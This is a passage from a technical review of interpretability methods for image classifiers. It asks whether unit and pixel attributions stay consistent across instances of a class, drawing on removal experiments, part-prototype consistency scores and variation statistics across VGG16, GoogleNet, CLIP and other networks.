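The weights $p_i$ are the same for every picture but the map varies, so the concept's direction stays fixed while its location can change. The map shows that the network detects the concept, but not whether the concept affected the output. To find that out, De Santis and colleagues combine the map with integrated gradients, which they compute for the layer's activations instead of the pixels.

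*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of concepts. It generates text descriptions for each class, such as "floppy ears", and uses a separate segmentation model to find the described features in the pictures. It multiplies a map of the concept's presence by a map of relevance, so that a region stands out only if it is high on both. It keeps a concept only if the segmentation model finds it in a large enough fraction of the class's pictures. This makes the explanations tidy, but it also selects for the concepts that are most likely to agree across instances. A car's grille, visible only from the front, might be dropped even if the classifier depends on it. Agreement between such explanations would therefore be weaker evidence about the network than agreement between explanations that include every channel.

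### One unit, several appearances

The sports-car example most directly illustrates the 2018 claim. Leino and colleagues found the channel with the most influence on "sports car" over "convertible" in VGG16's conv4_1 layer, and highlighted the pixels it responded to in each photograph. These pixels were usually on the car's roof. In one photograph, the two channels with the most influence on the "sports car" score alone responded to the wheel and the side of the car.

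The highlighted pixels move from photograph to photograph while the channel stays the same, as Leino and colleagues claim. This happens even in the eighth of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, although the paper limits its general claim to high layers. But the evidence is a row of pictures, and they do not count how often the channel marks the roof or how often another channel would have. Each unit in this layer also receives input from only a limited region of the picture, so the highlighted area is compact partly because of the network's design. The pictures show what the channel responds to, but not whether its influence was similar on every car.

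Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that marks one feature in two places on the same animal. An ordinary pixel map for a photo of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, highlighted mostly the head. Maps for individual channels separated a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from dotted plumage on the body. The "red spot" channel was also relevant at the tail, where the bird has a red stripe. Someone who concluded from the pixel map only that the head mattered would have missed that colour was part of the reason.

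Nguyen and colleagues call a unit multifaceted if it responds to many types of input, which can look very different from one another. They studied a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and looked first at the output units, one per class. For each class, they took the roughly 1,300 training pictures and recorded each picture's 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer. They reduced each picture's activations to two dimensions and sorted the pictures into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster and started image synthesis from this blurry average instead of random noise.

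The resulting pictures were very different. The "convertible" unit produced cars of several colours, from the front and from the rear. The "grocery store" unit produced shelves of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The "bow tie" unit produced ties on a white background, on people and on cats. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure for hidden units, using the 1,000 out of 50,000 pictures that activated each unit most. They report that units at every level were multifaceted, higher units more so than lower ones.

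This is good evidence that one unit can respond to very different pictures. It is weaker evidence of how many types of picture a unit responds to, because the researchers set the number of clusters to ten and the clustering method returns that many for any unit. The starting pictures also influence the result, since an average of shop fronts is likely to turn into a shop front. The variety is less surprising for output units, because the "grocery store" unit was trained to respond to every picture with that label.

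The "grocery store" unit also shows that a constant influence can mean little. Its activation is the class score, so its influence on that score is 1 for every picture by definition. A shop front and a shelf of apples receive identical attributions at this unit, though they have almost nothing visible in common. Some of the synthesised fruit images scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store".

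### One unit, several things

A shop front and a shelf of apples belong to the same class, but a unit can also respond to one visual pattern shared by different kinds of things. Dreyer and colleagues found such a channel in YOLOv6, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them. The channel responds to a wavy texture, which occurs in blankets on beds, bird feathers and the water around boats.

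The texture a channel detects can be part of the object for one class, such as a bird, and part of the background for another, such as a boat. Dreyer and colleagues measure this with a context score, the fraction of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, averaged over many detections. They found that a single channel's score can differ considerably between classes. To check the scores, they covered or altered the backgrounds of 60 detections and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. In YOLOv6, the context scores from concept relevance propagation had a correlation of 0.71 with this change, so its maps are a fairly good guide to whether a channel depends on the background. Activation maps overestimated the role of the background. For instance, a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in the picture, even though only one giraffe's detection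 was being explained.

The wave-texture channel fits the 2018 claim if its concept is "wavy texture", but not if it is "water". Someone who had seen only the boat images would probably have chosen "water", and would then have taken the channel's relevance for a bird as a sign that the bird was near a lake.

A channel from the watermark study presents the same difficulty. Achtibat and colleagues searched for the classes in which channel 361 was most relevant. They found that it helped the network recognise whistles, mops, screws, can openers and several other classes whose pictures contained watermarks, but they also found a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. The label "thin pale strokes" fits all of these, whereas "watermark" doesn't fit the whiskers or the web. Deleting the channel to remove the watermark's effect could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas.

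Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, so that no single description fits. Whether a unit qualifies depends partly on how abstract a description one accepts. An earlier study found a unit in another network that responded to both human and lion faces. These are one concept under the label "face", but the label "person" would leave out the lions and require a second concept. Neuroscientists found a neuron in the human brain that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and also to her printed name. A face and a word share no texture or shape, so the common element must be the person. A unit that responds to one subject in both pictures and text is multimodal rather than polysemantic. The "field" neuron described earlier, which was also active on three quarters of the pictures without fields, is a better candidate for polysemanticity, though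 a broader label might cover some of those pictures.

Units can also respond to the same thing but contribute differently to the output. Achtibat and colleagues compared four VGG16 channels that all respond to buttons or keys. All four were active on a picture of a remote control, but two that specialise in round buttons received positive relevance for "remote control", while one that specialises in laptop keys received negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. This does not contradict the 2018 claim, which concerns instances of one class, because relevance was computed here for a different output in each picture. It does show that a channel's example pictures cannot be treated as a description of its role.

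### Do part prototypes mark the same part?

Most of the evidence so far consists of selected pictures. With part-prototype networks, researchers can count cases instead, because these networks are designed with internal units that are supposed to stand for parts of an object. The first, ProtoPNet (2019), learns a fixed number of prototypes for each class. Each prototype is a vector of the same kind as those the last convolutional layer produces at every position in the picture. The network compares each prototype with the vector at every position and keeps the highest similarity. It then adds up these values with learned weights to get the class scores. A prototype for a bird's head should give a high value wherever the head is. The prototype's value is a trained version of the maximum in the four-pixel example.

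Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, tested whether such prototypes really keep to one part. They used CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species in which people have marked 15 kinds of body part, such as the back, breast, eye and leg. For each prototype, they took all the test pictures of its species and drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point of highest similarity. They then recorded which body parts fell inside the box. Let $a_{ij}$ be the fraction of these pictures in which part $i$ falls inside the box of prototype $j$. The prototype counts as consistent if some part reaches 0.8, and the consistency score is the share of all $M$ prototypes that do:

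$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\Big\}$$

If a species has 30 test pictures, for example, the same part must be in the box in at least 24 of them. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo marked the head and scored 0.97. Another marked the wing, belly or feet in different pictures and scored far below the threshold.

Huang and colleagues computed the score for several designs, each built on five different convolutional networks. The ranges below cover those five.

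| Design | Consistency score (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Full model of Huang and colleagues | 56.5–72.0 | 82.5–86.5 |

In ProtoPNet, more than two thirds of the prototypes did not reliably mark a single part, even though the network classified about four in five birds correctly. The more accurate designs generally had higher scores, and ProtoPNet's score rose during training. So training seems to produce units that follow a part from one picture to the next, but a network can classify well even if many of its units do not.

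Huang and colleagues suggest two causes for the failures. The first is competition between classes. A chipping sparrow and a field sparrow have almost the same wing, but training pushes a chipping-sparrow prototype to respond to the first wing and not the second. When the researchers changed the network so that a prototype affected only its own class's score, the consistency score rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. The second cause is that positions in a deep layer do not line up exactly with positions in the picture, so the box may land in the wrong place. Correcting for this added another 2 to 6 points. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from the maps rather than the prototypes.

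The score measures agreement about body parts, which is narrower than agreement about concepts. It is lenient when a box around the head contains several marked parts, because any of them is enough. But it counts hidden parts and features not tied to a part as misses. A unit like the "red spot" channel, which marks the head of one bird and the tail of the next, would therefore fail even though it responds to the same thing each time.

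The later *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than earlier methods on four of the same networks. It obtains its prototypes from classifiers with simple training and no special design, so the result is more relevant to the networks that Leino and colleagues studied.

In these networks, a score can also stay constant while its meaning changes. The prototypes in ProtoPNet act as the last hidden layer, where influence is a fixed weight and the consistency ratio $C$ is always 1. Influence alone would therefore make two cuckoo prototypes look equally consistent across instances, even though one always marks the head and the other marks the wing, belly or feet in different images. Relevance varies with the prototype's value, but it would not reveal this difference either if the wing and the belly matched the prototype equally well.

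More recent papers do not always distinguish these two kinds of agreement. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) also reports a "consistency" for part-prototype networks, but defines it as the average cosine similarity between the concept values of two pictures. This measure does not depend on whether a prototype marked the same part in both pictures. On the bird photographs, the paper's own network, PCMNet, reached 0.59 for pairs from the same species and 0.01 for pairs from different species, while ProtoPNet reached 0.51 and 0.10.

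On a collection of car photographs, the channels of a ResNet50, a standard classifier without prototypes, had the highest similarity within a class, at 0.83, compared with 0.55 for PCMNet. But the ResNet50 channels were also fairly similar between classes, at 0.27 compared with 0.02 for PCMNet, so part of their agreement was unrelated to the model of car. PCMNet's lower similarity within a class could partly reflect real differences between pictures. Alehdaghi and colleagues observe that pictures of the same class spread over several of PCMNet's prototype clusters, and suggest that different views of a car may activate different concepts, such as headlights from the front and rear lights from behind. In that case the concept scores should differ, because the network has used different evidence for the two pictures.

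## Removal experiments: does a class-average ranking hold for single images?

Leino and colleagues tested their claim by switching features off in order of their scores, once with a ranking for the whole class and once with a ranking for the single image, and comparing how fast the output fell. They did this for both pixels and units, and the result remains the most direct evidence for the claim.

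### The experiment on VGG16

The network was VGG16, and the pictures came from five ImageNet classes that Leino and colleagues picked at random. The test went as follows:

1. Score every pixel with integrated gradients, and every one of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer with influence. Leino and colleagues chose integrated gradients for the pixels because it had outperformed comparable methods.
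2. For each picture, rank the pixels and the units by that picture's own scores. This is the individual ranking.
3. Rank them again by their mean scores over the class. This is the mean ranking.
4. Set the pixels, or the units, to zero from the top of a ranking downwards, and record the output for the class that the network had predicted.
5. Average the curves over the five classes, on a scale where untouched pictures average 1 and an all-zero input averages 0.

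The individual and mean curves almost coincided for the units but differed clearly for the pixels, because the mean pixel ranking was a worse guide than the individual one. The unit curves also fell more steeply than the pixel curves.

The pixel result matches what we would expect from the two sports cars. Averaging over many car images probably ranks pixels near the middle of the frame highest. If a car is in the lower left corner, deleting pixels in that average order would then remove road and sky first, while following the image's own ranking would remove the car first.

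Leino and colleagues conclude that units with high average influence also tend to contribute consistently from image to image. They take the steeper fall as a sign that these units correspond to class-specific concepts.

### Class experts

Leino and colleagues also tried the reverse. For each class, they kept only the $\alpha$ units with the largest positive mean influence and the $\beta$ units with the most negative, and set the rest of the layer to zero. They call the reduced network an expert, and count its output as "yes" if its top label is that class and "no" if it is any of the other 999.

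They tried many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and kept the pair with the best recall, the fraction of the class's pictures that the expert recognises. For comparison, they built other experts from the units with the highest average activation.

| Class | Recall, full network | Recall, expert by influence | Recall, expert by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
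| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best experts used fewer than a quarter of the layer's units, and an expert could match the full network with as few as 1 per cent of them, about 41 units. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the units to match it, and with close to 1 per cent they recognised none of the pictures in any class that Leino and colleagues tried.

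An expert uses the same fixed list of units for every picture of its class. The pelican expert recognised 95 per cent of the pelicans using only a small part of the layer. The removal curves could not show that these units were sufficient, because a network may depend on units that are not sufficient on their own.

However, an expert can succeed even if the scores differ from picture to picture. For example, some of its units might matter only for flying pelicans and others only for swimming ones. The expert would still work, because the total for "pelican" only has to be higher than the total for any other class.

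Some of the improvement over the full network probably comes from weakening the other classes. Setting a unit that favours "stork" to zero, for example, may correct the label of a pelican that the full network called a stork. An expert could reach perfect recall by answering "yes" to everything, but its precision, the fraction of "yes" answers that are correct, would be very low. But Leino and colleagues report a precision of 1.0 for every classifier in the table.

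That figure is surprisingly good. The full network mislabelled between 35 and 86 per cent of the pictures in these five classes, yet it never gave one of the five labels to a picture of something else. The test may have contained few pictures from similar classes. Leino and colleagues also do not report using separate pictures to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and using the test pictures would tend to inflate the experts' scores. Both kinds of expert would share this advantage, so the comparison between influence and activation is more reliable than the comparison with the full network.

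### How far the small gap supports the claim

The removal results are plotted as curves, with no measure of how much the gap varied between pictures or classes. A small average gap could mean that the gap was small on every picture, or that the mean ranking did much worse on some pictures and much better on others.

A class-average ranking can do better than an image's own ranking because influence ignores activation. Suppose that on one image, unit A has an influence of 3 and an activation of 0, while unit B has an influence of 1 and an activation of 5. The image's own ranking removes A first, which changes nothing because A is already at zero. A class-average ranking that puts B first would do better, because removing B would lower the output by about 5. The experiment therefore shows that the class average is about as good as the image's own influence ranking, which may not be a very good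 one.

Five classes are also a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000. A varied class such as "grocery store" might have a wider gap than "pelican".

The comparison between pixels and units has a different problem, which is that the two halves of the experiment differ in several ways at once:

| | Pixels | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50,176 | 4,096 |
| Score | Integrated gradients | Influence |
| Score includes the feature's own value | Yes | No |
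| Layers of weights up to the class scores | 16 | 2 |
| Effect of setting to zero | A dot of one fixed colour | A value the unit often takes anyway |

The position of the layer matters because influence so close to the output varies little between images, even in a network with random weights. Leino and colleagues did not run the test on an untrained copy or on a lower layer, so it is unclear how much of the agreement between unit rankings comes from learned concepts.

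The choice of scores adds to the contrast. Integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from its baseline value, so a pixel's score changes with its brightness as well as with the network's sensitivity to it. Influence has no such factor. A fairer test would use integrated gradients for the pixels and conductance for the units, because conductance is the same method applied to a hidden layer. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove this with the chain rule. On the straight path from the baseline to the picture, $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes with $\alpha$ (here the position on the path). The sum over pixels in the formula for conductance is therefore the rate at which the unit's activation $y$ changes:

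$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

A program moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, multiplies the unit's gradient at each step by the change in its activation, and adds up the products. This takes about as long as ordinary integrated gradients, so computing time has not been a serious obstacle to a fairer test since 2018.

The numbers of pixels and units mainly affect how steep the curves are. One per cent is about 500 pixels or 41 units. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a wheel can remain recognisable without 500 scattered pixels. The slower fall of the pixel curves is therefore weak evidence that the units are closer to concepts. Removing square patches instead of single pixels would make the comparison fairer.

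Setting a pixel to zero is also more unusual than setting a unit to zero. A ReLU unit outputs zero on many ordinary pictures, but few training photographs are covered in identical dots, and the network may react to the dots themselves. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacement values for deleted pixels on a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. On both networks, deletion tests' ranking of attribution methods depended so much on the replacement value that the paper calls these tests unreliable. Both pixel curves in the VGG16 experiment used the same replacement value, so that choice cannot alone explain the gap between them, though it could have made the gap larger or smaller.

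### Filter scores in GoogleNet

Dhamdhere and colleagues instead tested whether class averages identify filters that are useful on new pictures. They used GoogleNet, another ImageNet classifier, and treated each of its 5,484 filters in nine layers as one unit. They chose four sets of five labels: five breeds of dog, five kinds of water vessel, and two random sets. One random set contained matchstick, meerkat, ruffed grouse, cheeseburger and toaster.

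Each label had about 50 pictures, of which 30 were for training and 20 for testing. Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged each filter's score over the training pictures of each label and selected the filters with the highest average for any label. They then trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. Its accuracy on the test pictures, over all four sets, was as follows:

| Filters chosen by | 5 filters (%) | 10 filters (%) | 15 filters (%) | 20 filters (%) |
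|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

Ten filters out of 5,484 were enough for fairly good accuracy on pictures that had not been used to choose them, given that guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Similar labels were harder to tell apart. With ten filters chosen by conductance, accuracy was 94.05 per cent on the random set with the meerkat and 68.29 per cent on the water vessels. With 15 filters, accuracy on the water vessels was 71.95 per cent for influence and 70.73 per cent for conductance, a difference of about one test picture.

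The result supports the general idea that a class average carries over to new members of the class. However, a filter can help identify a class without having similar scores on every picture of it. The experiment does not compare the class average with rankings for individual images. It also does not test the removal of pixels, so it cannot show whether units do better than pixels.

Some of the filters selected for one class also had high conductance on images from another. This happened with a "meerkat" filter on a picture of a titi, a small monkey, and with a "cheeseburger" filter on a picture of a bagel. These filters probably respond to a kind of fur or a kind of bread rather than to a single class.

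Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested removal on 100 individual ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and measured the fall in the class score. They repeated this for the other methods. The correlation between a filter's attribution score and the fall in the class score was 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for influence and 0.07 for activation. It was highest for gradient times activation, at 0.92, but they discount this figure because removing one filter at a time is almost the same calculation as gradient times activation.

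They then switched off filters together, in order of conductance, until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. By contrast, switching off the ten filters with the highest influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 pictures.

These removals used individual scores, so they do not test class averages directly, but they suggest that influence can be a poor guide to removal on a single picture. The individual ranking showed the same weakness in the VGG16 experiment. However, Dhamdhere and colleagues compute influence by averaging the gradient along the line from a black image to the picture, while Leino and colleagues use the gradient at the picture itself. The GoogleNet ranking also mixes filters from many layers, and influence depends on the scale of a filter's activations. Multiplying a ReLU filter's incoming weights and bias by 10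 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function and the filter's conductance unchanged, but cuts the filter's influence to a tenth.

### The dispute over completeness

The two groups also disagree about completeness, the requirement that a layer's scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Conductance meets this requirement, but influence does not. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to influence because of the example in which it has the opposite sign to the unit's contribution. They also point to the problem that motivated integrated gradients, which is that the gradient is zero for a unit whose effect on the output has already levelled off. Conductance still credits such a unit for its effect earlier on the path.

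Dhamdhere and colleagues also found the problem of signs in a trained network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Over 100 sentences, the average correlation between a filter's conductance and the effect of removing it was 0.88. For influence it was −0.43, so removing filters with higher influence tended to lower the network's score less. They attribute the negative correlation to a scaling factor that influence leaves out and that was mostly negative in this network.

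Leino and colleagues see no reason to require completeness of a measure of sensitivity, and they add that a measure that divides the output into shares need not satisfy it either. They cite Straffin's comparison of two voting power indices, which measure how much each voter affects the result. One index was complete and the other was not, and Straffin found that the right choice depends on how independent the voters are. Complete methods also need a baseline, and Leino and colleagues cite work showing that a badly chosen one can make attributions misleading. They suspect that each kind of measure has its uses.

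The removal tests cannot settle this because their design favours conductance. Setting a unit to zero measures how much its current activation adds to the output, which is close to what conductance estimates. A test that raised each activation by a tiny amount would favour the plain gradient just as strongly.

Completeness may also matter less for removal than Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest. It guarantees the right total for a whole layer but, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, not for the removal of only some units. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 10 per cent of units whose activations differed most from the baseline, reset them to their baseline values, and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. Conductance was no more accurate than the gradient times the change in activation, which is not a complete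 method. Their average errors differed by less than 0.3 per cent in both layers. DeepLIFT, another complete method, had an error 43 per cent lower than that of conductance in the second layer.

Taking the activation into account seems to help in removal tests. This matters for the 2018 claim because activations differ between images. Near the output, influence gives the most consistent rankings partly because it leaves out activations, which also makes it less useful for predicting what a removal will do.

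The film-review network is consistent in one measure that includes the activations, the sign of each filter's conductance. Over about 4,000 sentences, almost all of its 256 filters had either only positive or only negative conductance, so a filter that counted towards a good review in one sentence rarely counted against it in another. Only a layer of ten units separates these filters from the output, so the sign may depend largely on fixed weights.

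### Later tests, mainly on vision transformers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole experiment, which ranks both the pixels and the units of the same network, for each image and by class average. A study from 2019 to 2024 may have done so. Several recent studies have repeated parts of the experiment on the internal units of vision transformers, but without pixels.

The closest experiment is by Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*. They studied CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. To find its concepts, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions. Theirs had 30,000 directions, called components, with at most 64 active on any picture.

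They took 100 ImageNet classes with 50 pictures each and scored how much each component contributed to the match between a picture and its class name. They then deleted the ten highest-scoring components one by one, ranked by either the picture's own scores or the class average. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a better ranking. With integrated gradients applied to the components, the area was 16.85 for the picture's own ranking, 17.74 for the class ranking, and more than 25 for a random order. Using the class ranking instead of the picture's own therefore lost about a tenth of the improvement over a random order, which agrees with the 2018 result.

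Dreyer and colleagues also ran a control that the VGG16 experiment lacked. When they averaged scores over 500 random pictures instead of pictures of the class, the rankings became much worse. The class average therefore worked because it was specific to the class, not because a few components matter for every picture.

The comparison with the Logit Lens also bears on the dispute over influence, because the Logit Lens gives each component a fixed score for how well its direction matches the text, whatever the image. Its ranking for a class is therefore perfectly consistent across images, but its area was 20.02, clearly worse than both rankings by integrated gradients. Even in the last layer, the activations supplied information that the fixed ranking lacked.

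The agreement between individual and class rankings may be partly due to the choice of layer, as it was in VGG16. The components come from the output of CLIP's last block, which is followed only by a normalisation and a projection before the final comparison with the text. Each class average also included the tested image, though only as one of 50.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, tested class-level selections of neurons on new images. For each image, their method selects one neuron from every layer so that together they have a large effect on the output. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 2.40 to 5.28 percentage points in three standard vision transformers, and by 26.50 points in one pretrained to fill in missing parts of images. In most layers, the method selected some neurons far more often than others for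 images of the same class.

Wang and colleagues then used 80 per cent of the pictures to find the most important neurons for each class. On the remaining 20 per cent, they protected those neurons and set random fractions of the others to zero. Accuracy held up well, even when they removed a large fraction of the other neurons. This experiment resembles the one with class experts, but has the advantage of testing on pictures that weren't used to choose the neurons. Protecting five neurons per layer worked best, and protecting more made accuracy worse, which would be odd if every highly ranked neuron were useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that most neurons are redundant and that some may be harmful.

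Accuracy may also have held up because skip connections carry information past the layers that contain these neurons. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) report in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that removing all such neurons from one block of a vision transformer lowers performance by only about 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues removed neurons from every block, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a network can evidently tolerate losing many neurons whether or not it keeps the most important ones.

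Melander and colleagues used a different method to select channels for each class. They computed each channel's contribution for 50,000 pictures and trained an autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, they chose the group whose activity best matched the presence of that class. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, removing the 2 per cent of channels selected for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little except the target class. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions worked better than groups based on activations, just as influence had worked better than activation for the 2018 experts.

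Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks, which suggests that lower layers have fewer channels specific to one class. This supports limiting the 2018 claim to high layers. However, Melander and colleagues did not compare their class-level groups with rankings for single images.

Melander and colleagues' method was less effective on a vision transformer. It could still impair one class more than others, especially in late layers, but less cleanly than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of the network, removing the units most active for a class harmed other classes more than that class. They had summed each unit's contributions over all image patches, as one does over positions in a convolutional network. They suggest that this sum may suit transformers less well because a transformer does not automatically apply the same filter at every position.

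Removal effects are also harder to measure in transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), which removes groups of connected neurons, measured the fall in the class score for convolutional networks but the fall in accuracy for transformers. The paper explains that a transformer's normalisation layers can hide a change in the score even when the removal affects the final decision. The VGG16 experiment plots only the output for one class, so repeating it unchanged on a transformer could make both rankings look less effective than they are and the gap between them look smaller.

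## Statistics over many instances: how widely attributions spread within a class

A class-average ranking can work equally well on two images whose scores differ a lot. Finding out how much the scores differ requires computing them for many instances of a class and measuring their spread. Researchers have done this for channels in several image networks. For pixels, they have more often averaged or clustered heatmaps, which shows typical patterns but seldom how far a single instance departs from them.

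### The spread of channel scores

Dreyer and colleagues measured explanation variation in 2022 on four networks. UNet and DeepLabV3+ assign a label to every pixel of a photograph, while YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 are object detectors. For each prediction, the researchers scored every channel of a layer and divided the scores by the layer's total absolute score, so that each score became a share. For a class $t$ with $n_s$ predictions, in a layer with $n_c$ channels, the explanation variation is

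$$\sigma_t = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\big(R_j(x_i)-\bar{R}_j\big)^2}$$

This is the standard deviation of each channel's share $R_j$ over the class, averaged over the channels. The published figures are averages of this value over classes and layers. One of them is 1.12, which would be impossible if the absolute shares in a layer added up to 1, so the figures must be in percentage points.

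The study compares six ways of scoring a channel. Two use only its activation, either the maximum or the mean over positions, and one uses the gradient. The other three are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP-ε adds a tiny constant ε to the basic rule to prevent division by zero. LRP-z⁺ counts only positive contributions to each unit's sum, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions but still counts negative ones.

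Dreyer and colleagues also tested faithfulness on 100 random predictions. They switched off a layer's channels in descending order of score and recorded how much the output changed, so a higher figure means a better ranking. Each cell below lists the results for UNet, DeepLabV3+, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 in that order.

| Scoring method | Explanation variation (percentage points) | Faithfulness in removal | Channels that hold 80% of the attribution (%) |
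|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | 0.28 / 0.09 / 0.15 / 0.22 | 3.03 / 2.10 / 1.46 / 0.83 | 60.5 / 63.2 / 68.3 / 44.4 |
| Mean activation | 0.77 / 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.29 | 2.91 / 2.11 / 1.43 / 1.00 | 58.7 / 52.1 / 54.3 / 49.2 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 0.47 / 0.19 / 0.27 / 0.39 | 4.57 / 2.52 / 1.85 / 1.20 | 27.2 / 42.9 / 53.0 / 21.9 |
| LRP-γ | 0.66 / 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.56 | 4.90 / 2.78 / 2.02 / 1.34 | 22.2 / 34.1 / 41.5 / 17.8 |
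| LRP-ε | 1.12 / 0.65 / 0.73 / 0.94 | 4.32 / 3.24 / 2.39 / 1.45 | 26.6 / 37.9 / 35.1 / 22.5 |
| Gradient | 0.72 / 0.56 / 0.86 / 0.98 | 4.81 / 3.66 / 1.81 / 1.09 | 32.5 / 42.6 / 37.0 / 27.3 |

On every network, maximum activation varied least, but the two activation methods were also the least faithful. Low variation alone therefore does not make an explanation good.

One reason for the low variation is that activations are spread more evenly over the channels than relevance is, so no single channel's share is large enough to change much. With maximum activation, it takes 44 to 68 per cent of the channels to account for 80 per cent of the attribution, compared with 22 to 38 per cent for LRP-ε.

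Another reason, according to Dreyer and colleagues, is that activations do not depend on which object is being explained. In a street photograph with ten cars, the maximum activations are the same for all ten detections because they are computed over the whole photograph. Relevance is computed from one detection box at a time, so it can differ between detections. Some of the agreement between activations may therefore come from counting the same photograph repeatedly.

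More variation does not guarantee more faithfulness either. On DeepLabV3+ and YOLOv5, LRP-ε attributions vary more than LRP-z⁺ attributions and are more faithful. On UNet and YOLOv6, they also vary more than twice as much, but which method is more faithful depends on the test. Besides the removal test, Dreyer and colleagues ran a restoration test, in which they set a whole layer to zero and restored the highest-scoring channels first. LRP-ε was more faithful in the removal test on YOLOv6 and the restoration test on UNet, and LRP-z⁺ was more faithful in the other two cases.

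Some of the variation in LRP-ε comes from contributions that nearly cancel. Suppose two channels contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit, which sum to 0.1. The basic rule gives them 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. If the second contribution is −4.5 on the next image, the sum is 0.5 and the multiples are 10 and −9. A modest change in one activation cuts both scores to about a fifth, so the two channels might dominate the layer on one image and not on the other. LRP-z⁺ gives the first channel all of the unit's relevance on both images.

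LRP-ε and the gradient vary most in UNet's lower layers, where the theory of shattered gradients predicts the least agreement. But they also vary a lot in some higher layers, such as UNet's twentieth. This may be partly because a UNet usually has fewer channels again towards its output. The average absolute share is 1.6 percentage points in a layer with 64 channels and 0.2 in one with 512, so the same relative change produces a larger standard deviation in the layer with fewer channels. For the same reason, the figures are better for comparing methods on one network than for comparing networks.

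### Several strategies within one class

The 2022 study treats variation within a class as noise. It can also arise because the network recognises members of the class in different ways. Suppose a wheel channel has an average share of 20 per cent on cars seen from the side and 2 per cent on cars seen from the front, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points within each view. If the two views are equally common, the overall average is 11 and the variance is

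$$3^2 + 9^2 = 90$$

The standard deviation for the class is therefore about 9.5 points, although the channel is fairly consistent within each view.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, developed a method that can separate such groups, called prototypical concept-based explanations. It represents each training image by a vector $\nu$ of relevance shares, one per channel, and describes the vectors of class $k$ by a Gaussian mixture:

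$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each term describes a cluster of similar vectors. The weight $\lambda_i^k$ is the cluster's share of the class, $\mu_i^k$ is its centre, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how the channel scores vary together within it. The centre, called a prototype, represents a whole pattern of channel use, unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, which represent parts such as a wing or a head.

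For a new image, the method finds the cloud under which the image's vector is most likely and subtracts that cloud's centre from the vector. The difference shows which channels the network used more or less than usual. In the paper's example, a picture of a flamingo is closest to a prototype of flamingos standing in water. Compared with that prototype, the picture has more relevance on a "water" channel and less on a "red colour" channel.

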